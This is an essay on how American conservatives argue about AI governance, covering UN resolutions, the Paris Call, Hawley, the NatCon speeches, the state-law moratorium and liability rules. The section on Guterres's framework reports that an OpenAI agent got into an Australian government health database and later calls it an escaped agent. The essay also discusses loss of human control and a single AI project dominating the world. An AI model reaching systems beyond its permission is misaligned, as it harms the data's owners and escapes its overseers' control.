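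The EU also did not oppose the panel. According to *EU Statement* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), its delegates had praised the consensus that created the panel and welcomed the appointment of its members. In June they congratulated the co-chairs and said they looked forward to their first report.

The draft also promised to strengthen "digital sovereignty", which the American government had spent June arguing against. The Russian legal news agency RAPSI, in *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), reports that Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador, said some of the opposition arose because the text expressed concern about a few companies and states controlling the technology. Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) quotes him praising countries that don't want to be "dictated to by a handful of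 states and corporations", a phrase obviously aimed at American companies. This is awkward for American conservatives who distrust both the UN and Silicon Valley, because they could make the same complaint.

National conservatives can still cite this vote in support of their 2022 statement, which warned that international bodies increase the influence of autocracies. An autocracy wrote the resolution on AI and won the vote with the support of fewer than half the UN's members, although most rich democracies voted against it. The resolution is not binding, and the full Assembly was due to vote on it in December. But anyone deciding whether to give a UN body real power should ask who would write its rules, and this vote is evidence on that question.

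### Guterres's framework and the Paris Call

Kratsios spoke on 23 September at the Security Council's first session on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France called the meeting. On the same day Australia's prime minister disclosed that an agent from the American company OpenAI had got into an Australian government database of health statistics. No Australian law or licence could have governed the laboratory that the agent came from.

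Two days later, at the end of a summit in Washington, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI. The next round was due in November. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the summit produced no major breakthrough. The arrangement fits Hazony's principles well because the two governments agreed to share information without giving up any authority. It does little for Australia, which has no right to be told what they share.

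On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States didn't sign, but the contents were unlikely to be the reason, since the White House had by then praised outside evaluators in its accord with the industry and agreed to share news of incidents with China.

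Guterres went further on 23 November, calling on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). It isn't yet clear whether the sovereignty objection applies, because "independent oversight" could mean a published review of what governments report about themselves, inspectors, or a board that writes new rules. National conservatives would object mainly to a board with that power.

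Kratsios can fairly call this the drift he warned about. Fifteen months after the UN created a panel that writes reports, its secretary-general was asking for oversight. But the UN can't impose oversight on the United States without its consent, because the General Assembly can't legislate on AI and Washington could refuse a treaty or use its Security Council veto.

### Principle and its rivals

| Instrument | What it asks of a government | American response |
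|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | To receive reports | Let the terms pass, then voted against the members |
| UN Global Dialogue | To attend talks | Called it overreach |
| US–China incident channel | To share information | Agreed |
| Paris summit statement, 2025 | To endorse broad aims | Did not sign |
| Delhi Declaration, 2026 | To endorse broad aims | Signed |
| Declaration on AI Opportunity, 2026 | To endorse light regulation | Launched it |
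| Paris Call, 2026 | To endorse testing and shared alerts | Did not sign |

Nothing in the table lets an outsider overrule a government, yet the responses differ. A principle about sovereignty should lead to the same response each time, so the choices need another explanation.

Commercial advantage explains several of these decisions. According to Kratsios, more than three quarters of the billion people who use the leading American AI platforms live outside the United States. His government has signed or launched texts that encourage other countries to adopt AI, and has avoided some that emphasize restraint. But sales alone do not explain the Commerce Department's ban in June, which cut an American company off from its foreign customers.

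Competition with China is the other main possible explanation for American opposition to global AI governance. In Paris, Vance warned that countries that buy technology from authoritarian states tie themselves to a master. In June 2026 Christopher Landau, the deputy secretary of state, dismissed the "myth" of global AI governance developing at the UN and at the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, a body that China proposed. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* praised Kratsios's 2025 speech to the Security Council for saying that the UN would not dictate American policy and that America would lead in AI permanently. These claims are separate, since a country with no prospect of leading in AI could also refuse to let the UN dictate its policy.

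Washington seems to want to deal with Beijing directly and to avoid forums where China can gather votes. It signed the Delhi Declaration and set up the incident channel, though both included China. At the UN, China often acts alongside the Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, and its diplomats favour working on AI there. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China is not opposed to international oversight within the UN framework. Washington's apparent preference explains most of the table, but not the Paris Call, which neither country signed.

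American votes against AI texts at the UN are weak evidence of a considered view about AI, because the administration also votes against many resolutions unrelated to AI. On the day of the Russian draft, it opposed a resolution on sand and dust storms, which passed by 179 votes to 3, because the text mentioned meetings held in Tehran. A year earlier, only Argentina had joined it in voting against a text on digital technology.

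This policy is recent. In 2024 the United States sponsored the first General Assembly resolution on AI, and the British diplomat Kariuki thanked Biden's secretary of state for it in *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*.

Officials can act from several motives, and nobody outside the government can say how much each one mattered. Concern for sovereignty probably explains why the administration would refuse a binding world regulator, but it doesn't explain the vote against the panel. The principle of sovereignty may still be right even if American diplomats apply it selectively.

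### What a country loses by refusing

The strongest case for international rules rests on self-government rather than expertise. In a simple example, five countries are each deciding whether to require expensive safety tests. A country that skips the tests gains 10 units, but its untested models cause 15 units of expected harm, spread evenly over all five countries. Each government does better by skipping, whatever the others do, because it gains 10 and suffers only 3 of the harm it causes. If all five skip, each gains 10 and suffers 15. Every electorate would be better off if all five tested, but none can bring that about by voting at home, so each has reason to want a treaty.

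The argument depends on its numbers. If each country's models harmed only its own people, each country would bear the full harm of 15, and every government would require tests without a treaty. If the total harm were 9 instead of 15, all five would be better off skipping the tests. The dispute should therefore be about how large the harm is and how much of it crosses borders. Few of the Americans' statements about technocrats and fear address either question. The Australian database is slight evidence that some harm crosses borders, but it caused far less damage than would justify a world regulator.

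Critics reply that a treaty only works if people keep it, and that China would cheat. This is a serious objection to declarations, which nobody can enforce, but it is also an argument for inspection, which has a conservative precedent. Under the treaty that Ronald Reagan signed in 1987 to abolish intermediate-range missiles, Soviet inspectors watched the gates of a rocket plant in Utah for thirteen years while Americans watched one in Russia. The Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5. The United States left in 2019 because Russia had broken the treaty after the inspections ended. A data centre is as hard to hide as a rocket plant, but inspectors would find it much harder to tell what it was producing, and no one has yet shown that they could do so reliably.

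If the United States refuses inspectors at home, it can't expect China to admit American ones. That access is the largest thing the United States would lose, and it matters most to people who think the race with China is the main danger.

A country that refuses to join an agreement also loses its say over the wording. The United States never joined the UN's Law of the Sea convention, partly because conservative senators objected to its seabed authority. That authority has spent years drafting rules for deep-sea mining, and the Americans can attend its meetings but not vote. This has done the United States little harm, and in 2025 Trump ordered officials to license mining in international waters under American law instead, which a smaller country could hardly do. American AI companies can also take on duties that their government had no part in writing, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they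 signed the Paris Call.

Some useful treaties would require very little of governments. In April 1986 the Soviet Union said nothing for two days about the explosion at Chernobyl, until workers at a Swedish power station found radioactive dust on their shoes. Within five months governments had written a convention that obliges a state to tell others promptly about a nuclear accident that might affect them. The Reagan administration signed it on the first day it was open for signature. The convention created no power to overrule anyone. A similar agreement about escaped AI agents would have given Australia a right to be told.

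## Conservative arguments against rule by AI companies

Some American conservatives regard decisions that AI companies make without public input as rule by unelected experts. OpenAI's staff, for example, decided how to test the company's agents, and neither Australia nor American voters had a say in what those agents were doing. These conservatives share the premises of those who oppose licensing boards and UN panels, but they conclude that the government should regulate AI companies more strictly.

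### "The administrative state, now venture-backed"

Senator Josh Hawley makes the argument most directly in First Things' *The American Covenant’s Answer to AI*. In his account, the early twentieth-century writers Herbert Croly and James Landis thought ordinary citizens could not govern a complex economy and wanted experts to do it for them. Hawley sees "the administrative state, now venture-backed" in Silicon Valley's similar claim that AI is too complicated for Americans and that a few brilliant people in California should design it.

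The argument starts from the premise that decisions that change how a whole people lives require that people's authority, and that expertise does not confer it. Hawley adds that the heads of AI companies are making such decisions, for example about which jobs machines will do and how chatbots will talk to children, and that voters cannot remove them. He concludes that elected legislators should decide instead. Someone who objects to rule by a panel of scientists already accepts the premise, so to reject Hawley's conclusion he has to dispute the claim about companies.

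Estlund asked what makes the expert boss. A defender of AI companies can answer that a company is nobody's boss, because it only sells things, and a customer who dislikes ChatGPT can close it. This is a good answer for customers. But a job applicant rejected by an employer's software never chose that software, and the neighbours of a data centre may never use the models it runs. Hawley describes Festus, a Missouri town of 12,000, where nearly forty residents questioned the council about a $6 billion data centre. The council approved it, and voters could punish the decision only afterwards, when they removed every member who was up for re-election a week later.

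Hawley also argues that Americans have long shaped their economy by moral choice. His example is the Homestead Act of 1862, which offered settlers 160 acres each and, he says, kept a new landed gentry from taking over the West. Six weeks after signing it, Lincoln signed the Pacific Railway Act, which granted railway companies enormous tracts of western land. This history supports Hawley's claim that Congress may decide how a new source of wealth is shared, but it gives less reason to expect Congress to side with small owners.

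### The 2025 National Conservatism conference

The conservatives who hold this view had their most public argument with the tech right at the National Conservatism conference in Washington in September 2025. Geoffrey Miller's speech there, published in full as *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (2025), argued that superintelligence, meaning AI vastly smarter than all humans, would ruin everything his audience cared about.

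Miller began with the risk of extinction, telling the audience that the more people know about AI, the higher they put the chance that it will doom humanity, and that most safety experts put it at 20 per cent or more. He was appealing to expert opinion before people who had come partly to hear experts criticised. One weakness of this argument is that people who fear AI are more likely to become safety researchers, so their alarm may be a cause of their expertise as well as a result of it.

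Miller had found that many people are indifferent to extinction, so he spent most of the speech on what would happen if the industry's plans succeeded. AI tutors would teach every child "Bay Area leftist, secular, globalist, transhumanist values." This is Gottfried's therapeutic state with a company in place of the government. In Miller's account of the plan, AI would also take all the jobs. AI companies would earn all the income and pay most of it in tax, and the government would hand it out as welfare. Families would depend for generations on the companies' willingness to keep paying.

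Miller wanted to stop the development of superintelligence everywhere, through strict regulation, treaties and a campaign to shame anyone who builds it. He thought China would agree because superintelligence would take power from the Communist Party as well, so neither country would gain by cheating. This reasoning holds if both governments are nearly certain of disaster. A government that put the risk at five per cent might build superintelligence anyway, and one that suspected its rival of thinking so might try to build it first. Miller's plan therefore needs inspectors. He asked for treaties in the same speech in which he called the AI industry "aggressively globalist", but the movement's 2022 Statement of Principles leaves room for such treaties.

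A reader of the published speech complained that Miller had listed "Rationalists", a community that includes many AI safety researchers, among the people who worship the coming machine. Miller answered that technical safety work is often little more than "safety-washing" for the companies. He distrusts safety researchers because he thinks they help to sell AI, whereas Trump's allies voiced suspicion of them a year later because they thought the researchers wanted to stop it.

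Shyam Sankar of Palantir defended the builders at the conference, and Altman and Zuckerberg were guests at the White House the same week. UnHerd (2025) divided the speakers into "dynamists", who promised independence from China and from natural limits, and "preservationists", who promised independence from digital distraction and the "mandarins of Silicon Valley". The two sides came closest to agreeing on children, with broad support for age checks for pornography, phone-free schools and limits on AI companions. Steve Bannon, who sided with the preservationists, closed the conference. He said he did not want people in Silicon Valley, whose loyalty to the country he doubted, making decisions for Americans.

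### Whether laissez-faire leads to a world government

Free-market conservatives usually warn that regulation gradually leads to tyranny. In 2026, Compact, a magazine that Sohrab Ahmari helped to found, published *AI and the Crisis of ‘Classical Liberalism’*, which applies the same warning to leaving AI unregulated. The article borrows Nick Bostrom's idea of a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asked whether one AI project could get far enough ahead of the others to dominate the world. If that can happen, a government that leaves the industry alone may end up with the world state it hoped to avoid.

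The Compact essay's main example is Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who says he opposes almost all AI regulation. Ball wrote that AI may one day perform enough of the state's functions to allow "new architectures of civilization", an idea that intrigues him as a classical liberal and frightens him as a conservative. The essay argues that such a project would remake the world from the top down, which classical liberals are supposed to oppose. Ball replied that he does not expect a singleton. He thinks the best precedent is the Industrial Revolution, which nobody planned and "ended up for the better", though he grants that a reasonable person at the time might have opposed it.

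Several companies in the United States and China have stayed within months of one another in AI development, which supports Ball's view. The lead might grow quickly, though, if the most advanced AI became much better than people at improving AI. Compact's argument here relies on what people in the industry believe about their own products, and they also raise money by describing how powerful those products will be.

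Peter Thiel opposes AI regulation because he fears a one-world state. Even a small chance that a company could create one weakens his argument, because the same fear is a reason to watch companies too. Someone who fears a single ruler might still prefer alternatives to a licensing board, such as breaking up large AI companies or letting everybody download powerful models so that nobody has a monopoly. Free downloads would make a single ruler less likely, but they would also make it more likely that an amateur could make a nerve agent, so the choice depends on which danger is greater.

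Another essay in Compact raises a similar fear without assuming a singleton. It argues that governments respect citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers and soldiers. If machines did the work and the fighting, rulers could live on AI revenue as some autocrats live on oil. The comparison is useful, but oil wealth does not always lead to autocracy. It has mostly helped rulers who were already autocrats, while Norway was a settled democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. A country with strong institutions might therefore remain democratic after an AI windfall if voters secured their control of the money before it arrived.

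The same essay argues that because most conservatives assume regulators are ineffective and biased, it makes no sense for them to let AI spread in the hope that good regulators will control it later. It calls that hope "technocratic hubris" and asks for "rejection, not regulatory fiddling", meaning an end to the pursuit of superintelligence and limits on AI that imitates human beings. This is a sound argument against delay, but a ban also needs officials to enforce it, and if they are as incompetent as the essay assumes, they will enforce it badly too.

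### Pope Leo XIV and his readers

Conservative critics of AI companies gained a powerful ally in May 2026, when Leo XIV (2026) signed *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical on protecting the human person in the age of AI. He signed it on the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, which had defended industrial workers. Richards (2026), in *Pope Leo's Message in 'Magnifica Humanitas'*, approved of the pope's view that technology "is never neutral", because it takes on the character of the people who devise, finance, regulate and use it. Since this view covers regulators too, the pope does not assume that officials have purer motives than investors.

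PBS's *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto* reported that Pope Leo repeatedly criticised the concentration of power and data in a few private hands and called for external regulation of the companies. Contending Modernities' *A Tale of Two Cities* quotes him praising democracy for preventing "small elite groups" from monopolising power. An opponent of licensing could use that passage against a board of scientists as easily as Hawley could use it against a company.

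Theorists of the managerial class blame a group of people, but in the encyclical Leo blames a way of thinking. He opposes the "technocratic paradigm", Pope Francis's term for making decisions solely on the basis of efficiency, control and profit. A chief executive, a civil servant or an elected president can fall into it, so electing better people or closing an agency would not end it.

Ahmari (2026) sees Leo XIV's encyclical as a defence of a universal truth about the good that human reason can know. He compares it to *Rerum Novarum*, which called for the state to enforce just pay and for workers to form unions, rather than leaving wages to the kindness of factory owners. Leo XIV, he writes, likewise will not let a few men in California decide unchallenged. Ahmari also sees a role for transnational institutions, because Leo thinks AI is too large a problem for nations to handle alone.

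The encyclical's support for international bodies divided the Catholic right. According to Ahmari, traditionalist critics called the pope a "Boomer" besotted with the United Nations. Hawley cites the encyclical's warning against building a new Tower of Babel but omits this support. Lee, in *The Pope Is Not a Post-Liberal*, objects that post-liberals also read the text selectively, finding in it their own argument that liberalism is too individualistic. Compact's *The Thinker Who Foresaw Pope Leo’s Critique of AI* turns to the priest and social critic Ivan Illich, who thought the conflicts of modern life were fundamentally religious. If he was right, disputes about who may release an AI model are partly about what a human being is, so testers cannot settle them.

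Leo's critics and admirers on the right mostly agree with him about the companies. They disagree about who should hold the authority that a government takes from those companies, a question Benedict XVI's proposal for a world authority had already raised.

### Would AI end the managerial class?

In *Will Artificial Intelligence Dismantle the Managerial Class?*, the writer Aaron Renn applies Burnham's ideas about managers to AI companies. He suggests that AI could run the large organisations that now need managers. Uber's drivers already take instructions from software rather than from a boss in the usual sense. Renn expects AI to replace some middle managers and direct the rest in the same way, returning power to the few people at the top.

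In Burnham's theory, managers rule because production stops without them, so they would lose power if AI could do their work. A conservative who wants only to be rid of the managers would welcome that. Renn notes that a president whose agencies ran on AI would face far fewer officials able to obstruct him. But he thinks the result may be worse than rule by managers, because the most likely bad outcome is that AI gives too much power to dictators or oligarchs. He describes tenants in Atlanta who could not find out who their landlord was because they dealt only with contractors and software, though the landlord could easily evict them.

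Burnham would have understood the worry, since he thought liberty needs opposing powers, and officials who can obstruct a president are one of them. Renn's argument also omits the risk that a president who replaced his officials with AI would depend on whoever built and maintained it. The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic showed that a supplier can refuse. Power might therefore move from the civil service to an AI company's staff instead of to the president. Renn does not conclude that anyone should suppress AI, since the industrial age that produced the managers also lifted most people out of subsistence farming.

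The tech right replies that AI founders are rebels against the managers, but Burnham expected successful rebels to become the next rulers. Andreessen draws on Burnham to make the tech right's argument, and the Department of Government Efficiency, the team Elon Musk led in 2025 to cut federal spending and staff, acted on a similar idea. The New Atlantis calls the department the most ambitious expression of the alliance between technologists and traditionalists, and brilliant in principle, since both groups wanted a smaller bureaucracy.

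Some AI leaders are also less like Henry Ford than the theory requires. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, he had no direct stake in the company. He was back within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave and Microsoft offered to hire them. The staff's ability to do the work outweighed the board's legal power to dismiss him, which makes the episode a strong example of what Burnham meant by managers in control. Zuckerberg, who holds most of the votes at Meta, fits Andreessen's picture much better.

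The American Conservative argues that builders are often right about stagnation and bureaucracy, and that the right should listen to them but not make them its governing class. It reasons that their work rewards speed, scale and market share, which does not teach anyone how to judge questions about family, citizenship or the constitution. A story in the New Atlantis essay supports this view. A prominent investor had predicted that AI would produce a flood of small businesses, but when asked afterwards which ones, he named AI replacements for call centres.

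### The ten-year ban on state AI laws

These differences moved from magazines to Congress in 2025, when Republicans had to vote on them. In May the House passed Trump's main tax and spending bill by 215 votes to 214, with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI regulations for ten years. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a populist Republican from Georgia, later said she had not known about the clause and would have voted against the bill because of it. In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied the ban to federal money for broadband.

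Supporters said that fifty sets of rules would hurt start-ups most and help China. They also argued that state laws could weaken self-government. A company seldom builds a different model for each state, so the strictest large state can end up writing the rules for everyone. A Texan would then live under a California law despite having no vote in California, and his complaint would be much like the Hungarian's about the EU.

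Federal law normally overrides state law by replacing it with a federal rule, so voters can still hold somebody responsible. The clause would have barred states from regulating AI for a decade without setting federal rules, leaving the decisions to the companies. Conservatives who had spent years attacking federal power had to choose between the states and the industry. Hawley, Bannon and seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, opposed the clause.

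Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a state that protects musicians from AI copies of their voices, agreed with Cruz to a compromise five-year ban on state AI laws. It exempted laws on child safety and people's likenesses, unless they placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Federal judges would have had to decide which burdens were undue. Blackburn soon withdrew from the deal, saying the wording would still let technology companies exploit children, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

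The margin of the Senate vote exaggerates the agreement. Once the deal had failed, even Cruz voted to remove his own measure, so the vote shows that almost nobody wanted to defend it in public. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, pursuing by executive action much of what the Senate had refused to enact. The New Atlantis counts this among "repeated efforts to prevent states from imposing even the mildest constraints". Anyone who objects to lawmaking by the executive branch has reason to object to this order.

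### The Pro-Human Assembly

By 2026 the opponents of the ban had found allies outside the right. In March a coalition of faith groups, conservative media figures, labour unions and progressive organisations issued *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which Hardin (2026) announced for the Future of Life Institute in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*. The signatories warned of a race to replace people that would concentrate power in "unaccountable institutions and their machines". Populist conservatives and trade unionists could both endorse this warning without saying what should hold the institutions to account.

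That question came up at the institute's Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September, the day after Trump called the fear of AI a hoax. The socialist senator Bernie Sanders spoke first, followed by Bannon. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reports that Sanders called regulating AI "as American as apple pie" and that Bannon said Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs". Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party before turning to rules at home.

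Sanders's and Bannon's plans would give power to different people. Sanders's treaty would need inspectors whom the Chinese government also trusted. Bannon is a populist who distrusts federal officials, but his quarantine would rely on export controls, which would give those officials more of the power they used secretively against Anthropic in June.

The Assembly's host, the Future of Life Institute, was also awkward for Bannon because its founders included Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, the METR donor. Critics of the "doomer" network could have used the Assembly as evidence against him, but sharing a platform with his hosts does not show that he had adopted their plans, and he told them plainly that he wanted something else.

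In *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?*, Nicastro (2026) sums up the White House's main argument that week as the need to beat China. Compact's *On AI, Bernie Is the Last Conservative* had already described it as odd that a socialist was almost the only politician to show a conservative's caution about a leap into the unknown.

### Whether conservative rules avoid expert discretion

Hawley's own licensing bills, and the pre-release approval that Trump's allies asked for in their letter, would require a body of officials to judge AI models. Other conservatives look for rules that need no such body. The five kinds of rule they propose most often differ widely in how much they leave to specialists.

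Hawley would forbid AI to take over jobs that he thinks only people should do, such as dispensing medication, counselling and arguing in court. He would also keep human drivers in commercial lorries. Legislators can write such rules themselves, and a police officer can see whether a lorry has a driver. Enforcement is harder when a pharmacist approves whatever the software suggests. A ban on superintelligence, the boldest conservative proposal, would be much harder still to enforce and would depend on experts more than most of the modest proposals do. Compact's essay against regulatory fiddling compares AI to human cloning, but a statute can describe cloning as an act. Superintelligence is a level of ability, so somebody has to measure it. Either Congress would pick a crude measure, such as computing power, which would soon go out of date, or testers would decide when a system is too capable.

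*Here's What a Conservative Approach to AI Regulation Could Look Like* (Bolt, 2026) proposes using existing tort law, under which people who suffer harm can sue. A jury of ordinary citizens decides the case, and its verdict directly binds only the parties. The jury may need experts to help it decide whether a safer design was possible, but they testify in public, the other side can question them, and the judge decides which ones the jury may hear. Megan Garcia used this route after her son, who had confided in an AI companion, died by suicide. In 2025 a federal judge let most of her suit go ahead, and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026. The family did not have to persuade a regulator first, but no jury ruled on whether the design was defective, so the next family has no verdict to rely on.

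In the spring of 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee voted 22 to 0 for the GUARD Act, Hawley's bill to keep minors away from AI companions and punish companies whose chatbots solicit children sexually or encourage self-harm. Setting the age at eighteen is openly a political choice that legislators can defend without a study, though prosecutors still have to decide which chatbots count as companions. The bill also requires companies to check ages, which usually means that adults must show identification or submit to a face scan. It therefore depends on the private firms that run those checks, which voters cannot remove any more than they can remove AI companies.

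**State law.** Leaving AI to the states moves the decision closer to the people it affects, and a bad rule does less damage in one state than in fifty. Specialists may still make the decisions, since a state agency can be as technocratic as a federal one. Voters have more say over enforcement, though, because 43 states elect their attorney general, who usually enforces such laws, while the president appoints the federal one. *A Conservative Approach to AGI*, published in the Claremont Institute's online magazine The American Mind, accepts states as laboratories for policy but argues that existential risks require federal and international coordination, which would leave the hardest technical judgments to the bodies conservatives trust least.

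**Product standards.** Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, rejects the libertarian "do nothing" strategy in *Trusting the market on AI isn’t conservative. It’s dangerous* (Washington Examiner, 2026). He asks for clear rules on "transparency, accountability, and fair access". These terms are unclear until someone, usually an agency, specifies what a company must disclose and to whom it must give access. Car safety is the obvious precedent. In 1966 Congress told federal officials to write safety standards, and engineers have worked out the details since. The officials had wide discretion, but their decisions could be challenged in court. In 1981 Ronald Reagan's appointees cancelled a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts, and two years later the Supreme Court found that they had not given adequate reasons.

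Voters have already begun to handle a version of this problem with data centres. Hawley would forbid companies to build more of them until they agree to supply their own power and protect household bills. Judging whether a given contract protects those bills requires engineers and accountants, and state utility commissions employ both. In most states the governor appoints the commissioners, but Georgians elect theirs. In November 2025, after repeated increases in their electricity bills, they voted out two of the five. The new commissioners rely on the same sort of technical staff as the old ones, but they know that voters removed their predecessors.
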